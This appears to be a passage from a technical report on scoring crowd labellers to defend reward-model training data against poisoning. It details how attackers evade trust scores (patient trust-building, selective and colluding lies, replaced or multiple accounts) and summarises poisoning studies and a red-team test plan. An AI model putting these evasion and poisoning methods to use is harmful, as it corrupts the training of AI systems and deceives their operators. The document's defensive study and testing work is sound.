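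| Method | Online or batch | Needs known answers | Handling of adversaries | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective logic, as Guo and colleagues use it | Online | No, but can use them | Can reverse steady liars if honest people control the combined answers | Explicit for each labeller |
| Dawid-Skene | Batch | No | Can reverse steady liars; collusion breaks its assumptions | For answers, but not for labellers in the standard form |
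| Robust rank-one matrix completion | Batch | No | Tolerates a limited share of arbitrary or colluding workers | None for each labeller |
| Crowd-PrefRL | Online | No | Estimates users' reliability from shared comparisons | Reliability estimates |
| Corruption-robust RLHF | Batch | No, but needs the corrupted share | Tolerates any pattern of corruption, within limits and for linear models | For the reward, not for labellers |
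| TriTrust-PBRL | Online | No | Reverses steady liars if reliable labellers outnumber them | None for each labeller |

Subjective logic is the easiest of these methods to run while labels are still arriving, and it shows which labellers need more checking. Its weakness is that early wrong decisions affect later scores, whereas robust matrix completion can discard suspicious agreement before scoring anyone. An operator could use both, scoring labellers daily with subjective logic and periodically running robust matrix completion to look for groups whose daily scores are wrongly high. How well this would work is unknown. Subjective logic is not among Ma and Olshevsky's 12 rival methods or the three preference methods in Hosseini and colleagues' main tests, so the table compares designs, not measured performance.

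## How attackers keep or regain trust

An attacker who knows how the operator scores labellers can plan the lies around the score. The table lists six ways to do this. Every countermeasure has drawbacks, often including some for honest labellers.

| Evasion | Sign | Countermeasure | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earning trust before attacking | A long good record, then a run of wrong answers | Give old answers less weight | Less certainty about everyone |
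| Alternating good and bad behaviour | Wrong answers in bursts | Forget wrong answers more slowly than right ones | Honest mistakes count for longer |
| Lying only on chosen items | Errors that share a topic or favour one outcome | Score each topic separately | Less evidence behind each score |
| Replacing a distrusted account | New accounts that repeat a flagged account's errors | A low base rate, or a trial period | Honest newcomers have little influence |
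| Running many accounts | Shared devices, payment details or unusual errors | Identity checks and random assignment | Less privacy, and no choice of questions |
| Discrediting honest labellers | People who pass gold questions lose trust elsewhere | More labels per question | A larger labelling bill |

### Earning trust, then spending it

At a base rate of 0.5, a trust score stays at or above 0.5 until wrong answers outnumber right ones. A labeller with 40 right answers and no wrong ones has a score of 0.976. The score then falls below 0.5 only after 41 wrong answers, and below 0.3, the threshold in the simplest flagging rule, only after 95.

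The operator can make old evidence fade. Before adding each new answer, the system multiplies the labeller's alpha and beta by a forgetting factor, such as 0.9. The evidence from a labeller who is always right then adds up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which never exceeds 10. After such a record, k wrong answers leave

alpha = 10 × 0.9^k

beta = 10 × (1 − 0.9^k)

Trust falls below 0.5 once 0.9^k is less than one half, which happens at the seventh wrong answer.

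| Forgetting factor | Most evidence a record can hold | Lowest possible uncertainty | Wrong answers that take a long perfect record below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.167 | 7 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.091 | 14 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.020 | 69 |
| 1 (no forgetting) | No limit | Approaches 0 | One more than the number of right answers |

With a factor of 0.9, uncertainty never drops below about 0.17, so the flagging rule that requires uncertainty below 0.15 could never flag anyone. Honest labellers' scores also become less stable. For someone who is right 80% of the time, the score averages 0.75 but typically varies by about 0.08 in either direction.

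Evidence about a labeller should fade with each answer they give rather than with each day, because daily fading would let a distrusted labeller regain trust by waiting. Trust in the adversary from the earlier table, who gave two right answers and 14 wrong ones, would rise from 0.167 to 0.46 after 40 days without answering anything.

### Alternating good and bad behaviour

Forgetting also makes it easier to regain trust. After the seven wrong answers in the example, 13 right ones bring the score back to 0.8. Without forgetting, a labeller with 40 right answers and 41 wrong ones would need 127 more right answers to reach 0.8.

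An attacker can do this repeatedly. When the factor is 0.9, alternating 20 right answers with five wrong ones keeps their score between about 0.55 and 0.87, although a fifth of their answers are wrong.

One response is to make wrong answers fade more slowly than right ones. With a factor of 0.9 for right answers and 0.98 for wrong ones, the same attacker's score moves between about 0.33 and 0.54. But the evidence for an honest labeller who is right 80% of the time settles around 8 right and 10 wrong, which gives a score of 0.45. Bayes' rule would then start to reverse that person's answers. Only very accurate labellers score well, and even one who is right 95% of the time averages about 0.75.

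The timing of the errors is a better sign of an attack than the score. If an honest labeller's mistakes are independent and make up a fifth of their answers, the chance that any given answer begins a run of five mistakes is about one in 3,000. The attacker produces such a run every 25 answers. An attacker who spaces the lies evenly avoids this check, but can no longer concentrate them in a short period.

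### Lying only on chosen items

*Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning Attacks* (Tahmasebian, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) describes a simple form of selective lying, in which attackers who know only their own tasks answer some of them correctly to disguise themselves. Attackers who can see other people's answers can choose their lies much more carefully.

Miao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Attack under Disguise*, calculated which answers a few malicious workers should give to do the most harm to the Dawid-Skene model. Their attack looks for labels that maximise

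number of changed results + λ × sum of the attackers' estimated reliabilities

where λ sets how much the attacker values a good reputation. The procedure starts with a guess at the attackers' labels and runs the Dawid-Skene model on everyone's answers. It then adjusts the attackers' labels to increase the total, and repeats both steps. The attackers end up agreeing with the crowd on items they could not overturn and using the trust they gain on more vulnerable ones.

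Miao and colleagues added simulated attackers to three sets of real labels. In one, 64 workers had judged whether smiles in 2,134 photographs showed real enjoyment. When attackers made up 27% of the workers, they changed nearly half of the results. Two attackers with 250 labels each changed more than 10%. Attackers who always opposed the crowd had little effect because the model rated them very unreliable. The disguised attackers looked more reliable than many normal workers.

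The damage varied widely. The attack changed at most about 2% of the results for tweets about companies, which had 20 labels per tweet. The photographs had only about eight labels each, and people probably disagree more about smiles. These figures count any change from the result before the attack, so some changes may have corrected mistakes.

The main tests assumed that the attackers could see every normal worker's label. When the attackers saw labels for only 30% of the items, the attack still did more damage than random answers or constant opposition. Miao and colleagues tested no defence other than the Dawid-Skene model, but they argue that filters which trust people for agreeing with the majority would also fail. In separate work on crowd sensing, where a crowd supplies measurements, Miao, Li and colleagues designed disguised attacks, including one they call a "target attack".

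Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, attacked methods that combine numerical answers, giving more weight to workers whose answers are usually close to the combined result. In one dataset, 38 workers had scored the emotion in 700 texts from −100 to 100. Adding four attackers, about 10% of the crowd, produced an average squared error of 93.69 on the targeted texts, equivalent to a shift of just under ten points. The attackers stayed within the range of normal answers, so a search for extreme values would have missed them. When attackers made up 20% of the crowd, they received more weight than normal workers.

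Fang and colleagues then tested two defences. The first sorts the answers to each question, splits them into groups, takes a weighted average within each group and uses the median of those averages. Because the groups are in order, this amounts to averaging the middle answers and ignoring the rest, much as Guo and Kong's rule does. It also ignores an expert who is right when most of the crowd is wrong. The second defence removes the workers whose absence would change the results most. It did better than the first, but the operator has to know how many attackers there are. If the operator expects four and there are none, the defence removes four honest workers.

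Both defences reduced the error, but with 30% attackers, the first still left a squared error of 14.57 on a set of temperature forecasts, which corresponds to nearly four degrees when the square root is taken. The attackers had optimised their answers against the undefended methods, so an attacker who planned for the defences would probably do more damage.

The attacks in both papers grew stronger as the attackers saw more of the other workers' answers. An operator can therefore make it harder for attackers to disguise themselves by keeping answers private until labelling is finished, but outsiders then cannot check the results as they come in. Separate scores for each topic also help, although each score then rests on less evidence, as described earlier.

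### Replacing a distrusted account

Anyone whose score is below the base rate gains by leaving and opening a new account, which starts at the base rate. At a base rate of 0.5, the adversary with a score of 0.167 would need 12 right answers in a row to get back to 0.5.

Lowering the base rate removes this advantage. The table shows the effect on an honest newcomer who is right 80% of the time and on an attacker who answers perfectly while building trust.

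| Base rate | Answers the attacker needs to reach 0.75 | Answers the honest newcomer needs, on average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 22 |
| 0 | 6 | 30 |

If the base rate is cut from 0.5 to 0, the attacker needs four more right answers, but the honest newcomer needs 20 more answers. A larger prior weight would deter attackers better, but raising it from 2 to 20 makes everyone wait about ten times as long. At a base rate of 0.2, the attacker would then need 44 answers and the honest newcomer 220.

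In Guo and colleagues' system, a base rate below 0.5 also makes the Bayesian part reverse honest newcomers' answers. An attacker could exploit this by repeatedly opening new accounts and answering truthfully. The safeguard described earlier, which counts every score below 0.5 as 0.5, prevents both problems.

A more targeted remedy is for the operator to limit the combined weight that accounts with high uncertainty figures have on any question. This slows down a new project, where nearly every account has a high figure.

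The operator can also make accounts harder to replace by verifying identities, delaying the first payment, or starting everyone on gold questions. These measures turn away some honest people, including those who cannot wait for their pay.

### Running many accounts

Under Bayes' rule, one person who runs many accounts gains more influence than the extra votes alone would give. An account with 40 right answers has a trust score of 0.976, so its next answer multiplies the odds that this answer is correct by 41. If the attacker spreads the same 40 right answers evenly over four accounts, each has a score of 0.917 and multiplies the odds by 11. When all four give the same answer to a question, they multiply the odds by 11⁴, or 14,641. In a weighted vote, the four accounts count for 3.67 in total, compared with 0.98 for the single account. The increase is so large under Bayes' rule because the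 calculation treats the four answers as independent.

Tahmasebian and colleagues give the example of a driver who uses many fake accounts on Waze, a navigation app, to report heavy traffic on a road they want empty. Social networks usually look for such accounts using additional information, such as internet addresses and the connections between users. Some crowdsourcing methods use gold questions and group workers who behave alike. Shared addresses and similar behavior can be misleading, since colleagues may use the same connection and honest people may hold the same opinion.

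Random assignment limits the damage without identifying the attacker's accounts. If an attacker controls 30 of 1,000 accounts and the operator picks five people at random for each question, the attacker's accounts will form a majority on only about one question in 4,000. If labellers could choose their own questions, those accounts could form a majority on every question. But random assignment also stops specialists from choosing the topics they know, and it can't be used for thumbs-up votes on users' own conversations.

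### Discrediting honest labellers

When the operator judges people by whether they agree with the majority, colluders lower honest labellers' scores by outvoting them. *Information Theoretical Analysis of Unfair Rating Attacks under Subjectivity*, by Wang, Muller and colleagues, describes an attack called RepTrap, in which attackers target items with few honest ratings because a majority is easiest to win there.

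Forgetting makes this attack easier. If every trapped question counts as one wrong answer, then without forgetting, the score of an honest labeller with 40 right answers falls below 0.5 after 41 traps. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, seven traps in a row are enough. The operator can refuse to score anyone on questions with few answers, but then has less evidence about everybody.

Honest mistakes also help attackers. In *Resilience Against Bad Mouthing Attacks in Mobile Crowdsensing Systems via Cyber Deception*, Roy, Bhattacharjee and colleagues simulated 100 people rating a report of a real traffic jam. Sixty were honest but confirmed the jam only 75% of the time, so only about 45 of the 100 ratings supported the report. Forty attackers were therefore enough to make it look false. The people who reported the jam would lose reputation for telling the truth, and the system might ignore their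 next report.

Roy and colleagues propose counting a random sample of the ratings instead of all of them. In one example, 52 honest raters are each right 90% of the time and 48 attackers always deny that the event happened. Counting every rating almost always gives the wrong verdict. Counting a random sample of 16 gives the right verdict about 30% of the time, which is still worse than the 50% expected from a coin toss.

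Sampling does harm when most ratings are correct. If 60 of 100 ratings are correct, counting them all gives the right verdict, but a random sample of 16 has a correct majority only about 73% of the time. The best sample size depends on how many raters the attacker controls, which a real operator would have to guess.

### The worst possible attack

Defences against known tricks leave the operator a step behind attackers who invent new ones. Wang and colleagues therefore look for the most harmful strategy of all. They measure how much a rating reveals about the truth:

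information leakage = H(X) − H(X|Y)

H(X) is the uncertainty about the right answer before anyone responds, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The worst attack leaks the least information, whereas a reply from someone known to be honest and accurate leaks one bit on an evenly balanced two-option question.

Attackers can sometimes do more damage by lying only part of the time. Suppose that each question has two options, 20% of labellers are honest and always right, and the other 80% always lie. A randomly chosen labeller is wrong 80% of the time, so an operator who knows this can reverse the answer and be right 80% of the time. If the attackers lie only 62.5% of the time, a randomly chosen labeller is right exactly half the time and the operator learns nothing from the answer. Attackers can achieve this whenever they make up at least half the crowd.

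This analysis concerns one rating from one randomly chosen person. Over many questions, the honest 20% would always agree with one another, which could expose attackers who did not coordinate.

Honest disagreement makes the attackers' task easier. If honest labellers choose the answer the operator wants only 70% of the time, attackers who always lie need to make up only 29% of the crowd to make an answer picked at random worthless. Wang and colleagues prove that, in general, greater subjectivity makes a rating system less robust. Grouping raters by behaviour increases the information in their ratings whatever the attackers do. Excluding a whole group makes sense only in extreme cases. Asking people to rate separate features instead of giving an overall rating may not help and can make matters worse.

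### Why collusion is hard to defend against

In *Provably Secure Decisions based on Potentially Malicious Information*, Wang, Muller and Sun look for rules that guarantee a minimum chance of a correct decision whatever the attackers say. They assume that honest sources always report the right answer and that the operator knows how likely each source is to be honest. Under their rule, the operator finds the most probable set of honest sources that could explain the answers, and accepts what that set reports.

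Suppose three labellers are honest with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. The first says A and the other two say B. If A is right, the most likely explanation is that only the first is honest, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If B is right, the most likely explanation is that only the other two are honest, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The rule therefore chooses A.

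No other rule gives a better guarantee than this one when sources are independent. The rule ignores anyone whose probability of honesty is below 0.5 because, under the most likely explanation, that person is an attacker whichever answer they gave. This supports ignoring distrusted labellers instead of reversing their answers. However, a trust score is not quite the probability that the rule requires, because it also falls when an honest person makes mistakes.

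Collusion makes the problem much harder. If one member of a group is dishonest, the others probably are too, so the operator needs a probability for every possible set of honest labellers. With thirty labellers, there are more than a billion such sets. Wang and colleagues prove that finding the best rule is then NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large case in a practical amount of time. They offer faster rules that are optimal for some patterns of collusion, but to use them the operator must still know which groups are likely to be dishonest together, and colluders try to hide this.

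### Detecting disguised lies in preference data

Recent tests on reward learning have mostly tried to detect bad preference pairs rather than bad accounts. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) tested whether a reward model's scores could expose poisoned pairs used to train image generators. The best detector using these scores caught only 8.6% of poisoned pairs at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of clean ones. If 1,500 of 30,000 pairs were poisoned, it would flag about 129 poisoned pairs and 1,425 clean ones.

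Training methods that tolerate noise did not fully solve the problem either. According to *The Alignment Illusion*, they weaken the false preference but do not reverse it, and reinforcement learning then amplifies it. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, from October 2026, still describes defences against deliberately reversed labels in fixed preference datasets as a research gap, although Mandal and colleagues' proofs already cover this case for linear models.

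The operator cannot rely on visible faults in the reward model to reveal bad feedback. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped preference labels at random and found that the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers did not track the model's accuracy. The gap halved when 16% of the labels were swapped for a small model and 33% for a larger one. With half of the labels swapped, the data contained no information about preferences, but the scores still tended to rise with the length of the answer.

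## Testing the defence, and what published tests have found

A labeller score has to make the combined answers more accurate, identify bad labellers without accusing honest ones, and protect the system trained on those answers. Published tests of subjective logic mostly measure the accuracy of the combined answers. They provide less evidence about protecting the trained system, and almost none about telling bad labellers from honest ones.

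### Accuracy of the combined answers

The largest test is in Guo's thesis. It used the same set-up as the 2022 experiment, in which about five of 50 simulated labellers answered each of 1,000 two-option questions. Guo varied the standard deviation of the labellers' accuracy from 0 to 0.5 and ran every setting 1,000 times. Each figure in the table is the share of correct decisions, averaged over 50 values of the labellers' mean accuracy, from 0.51 to 1.

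| Standard deviation of labellers' accuracy | Guo's method | The same mixture with a Beta score | Bayes alone, better version | Weighted voting, better version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.817 | 0.802 | 0.754 | 0.829 |
| 0.1 | 0.835 | 0.821 | 0.770 | 0.836 |
| 0.2 | 0.873 | 0.861 | 0.804 | 0.842 |
| 0.3 | 0.896 | 0.886 | 0.826 | 0.843 |
| 0.4 | 0.901 | 0.891 | 0.827 | 0.839 |
| 0.5 | 0.897 | 0.888 | 0.819 | 0.834 |

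When all labellers are equally accurate, a trust score can only add noise, and weighted voting is about one percentage point more accurate than Guo's method. The more the labellers' accuracy varies, the more it helps to know which of them are reliable. When the standard deviation of their accuracy is 0.4, Guo's method makes about 99 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, compared with 161 for the best weighted vote.

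The rows with wide spreads are the closest this simulation comes to an attack. If accuracies follow a normal curve cut off at 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.4, about 31% of labellers are right less than half the time and 4% are always wrong. Much of the method's lead in those rows probably comes from reversing these labellers' answers, which weighted voting cannot do. An operator who treats every score below 0.5 as 0.5, as a safeguard, loses that part of the gain. Guo did not test the method with this safeguard, so a cautious operator should expect a smaller lead than the table shows.

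The second column bears on the complaint that subjective logic only renames Beta statistics. At a base rate of 0.5 the two trust formulas are identical, and the Beta version appears to differ only in counting every decision as one full piece of evidence. The gap of 0.9 to 1.5 percentage points therefore measures the benefit of using the confidence value, which a Beta score could also use. For most settings, Guo found no statistically significant difference between these two columns. Across all five rival methods, 1,084 of 1,500 comparisons were significant.

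In the 2022 version, Guo and colleagues also included a simple majority vote, ran each setting 100 times and found the same pattern. Voting did slightly better only when all labellers had the same accuracy and that accuracy was below 0.75. Of the 900 comparisons, 487 were significant.

The thesis also varied the number of labellers per question, at a standard deviation of 0.3. With two options and five labellers, Guo's method was right 89.6% of the time, while weighted voting needed ten labellers to reach 89.9%. For an operator who pays by the label, this is more useful than the difference in accuracy, because it suggests that the method can halve the cost of labelling.

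The lead shrank as the number of options grew. With ten options and five labellers, Guo's method scored 0.784, and Bayes with a Beta score reached 0.786. Simulated labellers who were wrong picked one of the nine wrong options at random, so they rarely agreed often enough for a wrong option to win. Colluders would all pick the same wrong option. Guo notes that honest mistakes, too, often concentrate on one tempting wrong answer in practice.

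Trust scores were less accurate than the decisions. Guo reports most of these errors only as curves. When all labellers were equally accurate, weighted voting with a Beta score had the smallest average error, about 0.1, and three of the rivals had errors of around 0.13. At standard deviations of 0.2 and above, Guo's method had the smallest error. Each labeller answered about 100 questions, and marking those answers against a key would give a typical error of around 0.03. A score that is off by 0.1 is good enough for weighting votes but is a poor basis for accusing a labeller.

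### Classifiers that lie on purpose

A later chapter of the thesis comes closest to testing the claim that subjective logic can identify malicious users. Guo replaced the simulated labellers with 50 programs that classify handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 images. "Good" programs gave their real answer, "lazy" ones picked an option at random, and "bad" ones worked out an answer and then gave a different one, which on a two-option question means always giving the opposite answer.

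Guo simulated two crowds. The weaker one had 21 good programs, 15 lazy and 14 bad, and the stronger one had 28 good, 8 lazy and 14 bad. Each run covered 1,000 images, and Guo ran each setting 1,000 times. The table gives the average accuracy on two-option questions, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

| Crowd and labellers per question | Guo's method | The same mixture with a Beta score | Bayes with a Beta score | Weighted voting with a Beta score |
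|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker, 5 | 0.891 (0.145) | 0.783 (0.310) | 0.632 (0.408) | 0.746 (0.052) |
| Weaker, 15 | 0.922 (0.194) | 0.758 (0.389) | 0.682 (0.430) | 0.901 (0.128) |
| Stronger, 5 | 0.945 (0.024) | 0.911 (0.174) | 0.746 (0.375) | 0.868 (0.036) |
| Stronger, 15 | 0.971 (0.018) | 0.923 (0.208) | 0.836 (0.331) | 0.949 (0.021) |

Guo's method had the better average in every row. Fewer than half of the programs in the weaker crowd were better than chance, which broke the honest-majority assumption as Guo and colleagues state it. The method still worked in most runs, presumably because good programs outnumbered bad ones by three to two and the lazy ones roughly cancelled out.

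The standard deviations, shown in brackets, are more worrying. A standard deviation of 0.194 around an average of 0.922 is roughly what would result if 96% of runs got nearly everything right and the other 4% got nearly everything wrong. That fits the failure described earlier, in which a few unlucky early decisions raise trust in the liars and the Bayesian part then reverses the honest answers. By the same reasoning, Bayes with a Beta score went wrong in about a third of runs with the weaker crowd and five labellers per question. Asking 15 programs instead of five did not make these failures rarer for Guo's method. A weighted vote that used Guo's cautious evidence also averaged 0.922 with 15 programs, but its standard deviation was only 0.027.

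An operator who trains one reward model gets the result of a single run, which can differ from the average of 1,000 runs. With a crowd like the weaker one, the weighted vote is probably the better choice once 15 people judge each question, because its results vary less between runs.

In the stronger crowd, the Beta version still shows signs of such failures and Guo's method does not, which is the thesis's best support for weighting evidence by confidence. But Guo found no significant difference between the two methods there. The test compares the ranks of the runs, so one disastrous failure in 25 runs may not produce a significant difference.

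With more than two options, the methods performed about equally well, as in the simulation. On ten-digit questions with five programs from the weaker crowd, Guo's method scored 0.669, compared with 0.667 for Bayes with a Beta score.

The experiment included 14 liars, but Guo reports only the average error in trust across the crowd. That average doesn't show how many of the liars the system would have flagged, or how many of the good and lazy users. The liars were also the easiest kind to detect, since they lied on every image and did not coordinate.

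### Training an agent with and without review

False feedback matters because it affects what the agent learns, and in the thesis Guo measured this effect in small grids. In one experiment, a single simulated adviser judged every step as good or bad, and Guo counted the steps the agent needed to learn the best move in every square.

| Grid | No false feedback | 5% false feedback | No human feedback |
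|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 with cliffs | 177 | 781 | 2,153 |
| 10 × 10 with cliffs | 2,831 | 7,041 | 43,642 |
| 5 × 5 with walls | 253 | 351 | 2,475 |
| 10 × 10 with walls | 2,240 | 4,361 | 31,497 |

When 5% of answers were false, learning took between 1.4 and 4.4 times as long, though it was still much faster than learning without an adviser. False answers did more harm when the feedback was more detailed. At the same 5% rate, an agent whose adviser gave graded scores never learned the whole of either cliff grid. This supports asking labellers simple questions.

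The false answers here were chosen at random again on each visit, so later true answers could correct them. An attacker who always gives the same false answer about one square would do lasting damage that more training would not fix.

The main grid experiment used five simulated labellers in the 10 × 10 grid with cliffs. Their average accuracy ranged from 0.51 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Guo and colleagues compared three systems. One stored each combined reward and sometimes reviewed it, one stored it and never reviewed it, and one asked the labellers again at every step.

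Between average accuracies of 0.55 and 0.9, the system with review ended closest to the best policy. Outside that range, the three systems performed about equally. Asking at every step took around ten times as much feedback and still did worse, because each new set of answers could replace a right reward with a wrong one. Without review, the agent needed almost twice as many training steps when average accuracy was below 0.8. Wrong rewards, once stored, were never corrected and could send the agent round in a loop. Of 100 comparisons between the system with review and the other two, 38 were significant.

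When labellers had an average accuracy of 0.7, an agent with five labellers learned the best move in about 90% of squares, compared with about 70% for an agent with one. Some of this gain, which Guo and colleagues present as a strength of their system, must come simply from having five people. If five labellers are each right 70% of the time and err independently, a plain majority is right 84% of the time. All three systems tested used the same trust scores, and none used a plain majority, so the results show the value of review but don't isolate the value of subjective logic.

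The measure also doesn't account for which squares the agent gets wrong. An agent that has learned 90% of the squares may be wrong about the one beside the cliff, which is the one an attacker would target.

None of the Southampton experiments included human labellers, coordinated or strategic lies, or a reward model trained on preference pairs. The agent learned from a table of 100 squares, where a false reward affects one square and one move. A reward model generalises, so a false preference about one answer can change the scores of thousands of similar answers. The accuracy results should carry over to preference pairs on which most people agree, because the calculation is the same, but there is no similar reason to expect the grid results to predict the damage to a language model.

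### Museum volunteers

Researchers have tried subjective logic on real contributors who tag digitised objects for museums. In *Automated Evaluation of Annotators for Museum Collections Using Subjective Logic*, Ceolin, Nottamkandath and Fokkink (2012) proposed a system that chooses annotators by comparing the object's subject with their expertise, and updates their reputations as it evaluates their work.

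The same researchers tested a related method on real tags two years later. In *Efficient semi-automated assessment of annotations trustworthiness* (Ceolin, Nottamkandath and Fokkink, 2014), museum staff judge a few of each contributor's tags, and the system uses these judgements as evidence to form an opinion about the contributor. It then gives each new tag its own trust value, weighting each judged tag by how close in meaning it is to the new one.

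Suppose staff have accepted "Japanese" and "Christian" and rejected "rose", and the contributor now submits "Chinese". Its similarities to those tags are 0.9, 0.63 and 0.57, respectively, so alpha is 1.53 and beta is 0.57. With a base rate of 0.5, the trust value is 2.53/4.1, or 0.62. The contributor's own reputation, from two accepted tags and one rejected, is 0.6. The system accepts the best 60% of this person's new tags, so it accepts "Chinese" only if the tag ranks within that 60%.

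The method correctly classified more than 80% of tags from a project with the Rijksmuseum in Amsterdam. It correctly classified about 70% of tags from Steve.museum, a project that collected tags for several museums' objects. But staff had found 76% of the Steve.museum tags useful, so accepting every tag would have been more accurate.

This happens because the acceptance rule rejects a fixed share of everyone's tags, which loses more accuracy than the similarity ranking gains. If a contributor's tags are good 76% of the time and the system accepts 76% of them at random, it is right about 64% of the time. The method is right 70% of the time, which suggests that the ranking does carry information.

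The Rijksmuseum result may have the same weakness. The 80% is higher than the 74% of those tags that staff rated highly. But one version of the method, with five judged tags per contributor, had an accuracy of 0.78, a precision (the share of accepted tags that were good) of 0.88 and a recall (the share of good tags that were accepted) of 0.88. These figures are consistent only if about 90% of the tags in that test were good, so accepting every tag would have been right about 90% of the time.

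Ceolin and colleagues also tried grouping contributors by when they worked, such as Monday afternoon, instead of by account. They report that this did better than scoring individuals, and it works for anonymous users. It would be easy to evade, since an attacker can work at any hour, and it would penalise honest people who work at the same times as attackers.

These contributors were unpaid volunteers whose tags varied in quality, and nobody planted hostile ones. The museum could also judge each tag, which the operator of a preference dataset often cannot do. Two findings still seem useful. Judging five tags per contributor on Steve.museum gave almost the same accuracy as judging 30 (0.71 and 0.72), so an operator can sort ordinary contributors by checking only a few items from each. Weighting evidence by similarity is also a less drastic alternative to keeping a separate record for each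 topic. Suppose a labeller has passed 40 audits on unrelated subjects and failed three on the subject of a new preference pair. Pooling the audits gives a trust score of 0.91. Weighting the unrelated audits by a similarity of 0.1 and the three failures by 0.9 lowers the score to 0.57. Nobody appears to have tried this on preference data, and it still depends on auditing the right subject.

In *Automated evaluation of crowdsourced annotations in the cultural heritage domain*, Nottamkandath, Oosterman and colleagues combined a subjective-logic reputation with a machine-learning classifier that looks for properties of annotators and annotations relevant to quality. A preference platform could use similar information it already holds, such as answering speed, to decide whom to audit.

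### Opinions about a dataset or a task

Two other studies apply subjective logic to human judgements without scoring the people who give them. In *Quantifying Dataset Trustworthiness from Labeling Bias Using Subjective Logic*, Ouattara, Krontiris and colleagues turn agreement and disagreement among annotators into an opinion about the dataset. A buyer of preference data could use this opinion to distinguish a dataset with few labels from one whose annotators disagree. Like other measures based on agreement, it is a weak defence against collusion, because colluders who all give the same false label make the data look more trustworthy.

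Dagenais and David did use human advisers. Before training began, a person marked squares on a 12 × 12 frozen lake as good or bad for the agent, and the researchers chose how much uncertainty to assign to the advice. The agent then made 10,000 attempts to cross without falling into a hole. Each figure is an average over 30 runs.

| Uncertainty attached to the advice | Successful crossings after advice on 10% of squares |
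|---|---|
| 0 | 8,908 |
| 0.2 | 8,608 |
| 0.4 | 4,727 |
| 0.6 | 2,738 |
| 0.8 | 1,908 |
| No advice | 607 |

Nobody in this study gave hostile advice, yet the same good advice helped less than a quarter as much at an uncertainty of 0.8 as at 0. A defence that treats most newcomers as doubtful could lose a similar share of the benefit of their feedback, and a test that includes only attackers would not reveal the loss.

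### Choosing the attacks to test

Operators cannot rely on a passing score from these studies and will have to run their own test. The easiest way is to start with preference data that records who gave each label, then simulate attackers by falsifying labels from some of the accounts. Each false label should belong to an account, because the defence uses each user's record. The test should also include honest users who look suspicious.

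| Simulated labeller | Behaviour | Part of the defence under test |
|---|---|---|
| Random clicker | Chooses either answer with equal probability | Separating carelessness from malice |
| Constant liar | Always chooses the worse answer | The basic trust score |
| Selective liar | Reverses 3 answers in 100, all on the target topic and nearly tied | Scores for each topic, and audits |
| Patient attacker | Answers well until trust reaches 0.9, then lies on the target | Forgetting |
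| Colluding group | Agrees on false answers to shared questions | The source of evidence |
| Account changer | Starts again whenever trust falls below the base rate | Base rate and checks on new accounts |
| Deliberate failure | Gets easy questions wrong, then answers the target question truthfully | Reversal of distrusted answers |
| Sincere minority | Consistently prefers shorter answers, for example | False alarms |
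| Confused labeller | Swaps the two buttons until someone explains them | False alarms, and recovery of trust |

The attackers should know the scoring rule and be able to adjust to it. One team could design the attacks and another the defence, with the thresholds fixed before the final round. Paid volunteers would make the test more realistic. The operator could ask some of them to push the reward towards a harmless target, such as answers that mention a particular colour, and offer a bonus to those who succeed without getting flagged. Their labels must stay out of the live system.

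The share of attackers should start at zero, to measure any harm the defence does when there is no attack, and rise through 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% until the defence fails. Recording the attackers' share of labels as well as accounts is also useful, since a few busy accounts can supply a large part of a dataset.

### Baselines and measurements

The first baseline is no defence at all, and the second is a majority vote with the same budget. If the defence spends money on gold questions and audits, the majority vote should get extra labels for the same sum. Among methods that estimate reliability, the natural comparisons are Dawid-Skene and robust matrix completion. *Peerannot* describes a Python library for crowdsourced image classification that includes ways of scoring workers and standard simulation settings, which could save some programming. Another baseline, which is easy to forget,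 is to remove as many labellers as the defence does, but at random, to show how much of a result comes from having less data.

A detection rate means little without its false-alarm rate, so the operator should fix the false-alarm rate and report the detection rate for each attack separately. The operator should also report how many false labels each attacker supplied before being flagged, because catching every attacker does not protect the model if all their labels have already been used in training.

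Damage has to be measured in the finished system as well as in the reward model, because the two can differ widely, as Rando and Tramèr found. The judges of the finished system should be people or fixed rules. A poisoned reward model would approve of the behaviour it had taught. A simple summary is

share of damage prevented = (damage without the defence − damage with it) / damage without the defence

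where damage is the change from a system trained on clean labels. In the RankPoison experiment, poisoning lengthened answers from 63.1 tokens to 85.6, so the damage was 22.5 tokens. A defence that brought the average down to 67.6 would have prevented 80% of it. The operator should calculate the same figure for side effects, such as the rise in harmful answers.

Tests need many runs to catch occasional failures. If a defence ends up favouring the attackers in 4% of runs, as Guo's method seems to have done in the weaker digit crowd, a test of ten runs will miss the problem about two times in three, and a test of 100 runs about once in 60. Few operators can train a language model 100 times, but simulating the labels and trust scores takes little compute. A sensible order is to run hundreds of label simulations, train reward models on a few dozen of them, including the worst, and build a finished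 system only for the most damaging cases.

Measuring the false-alarm rate also requires a large sample. To show with 95% confidence that a rule flags fewer than one in 1,000 honest labellers, the operator needs to test it on about 3,000 honest labellers without flagging any.

### What counts as a pass

The right thresholds depend on the harm an attacker could do. These would be a reasonable start for an assistant that gives ordinary advice.

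| Measure | Suggested pass mark |
|---|---|
| Cost with no attackers | Reward-model accuracy on audited pairs falls by no more than one percentage point |
| Honest labellers flagged | No more than 1 in 100 sent for review, and 1 in 1,000 penalised after it |
| Sincere minority | Penalised no more than twice as often as other honest labellers |
| Damage to the finished system | At least 80% prevented for every attack, at the largest share of attackers the operator expects |
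| Disastrous runs | None in 100 label simulations in which attackers end up with more trust than honest labellers |
| Value for money | Less damage than a majority vote with the same budget |

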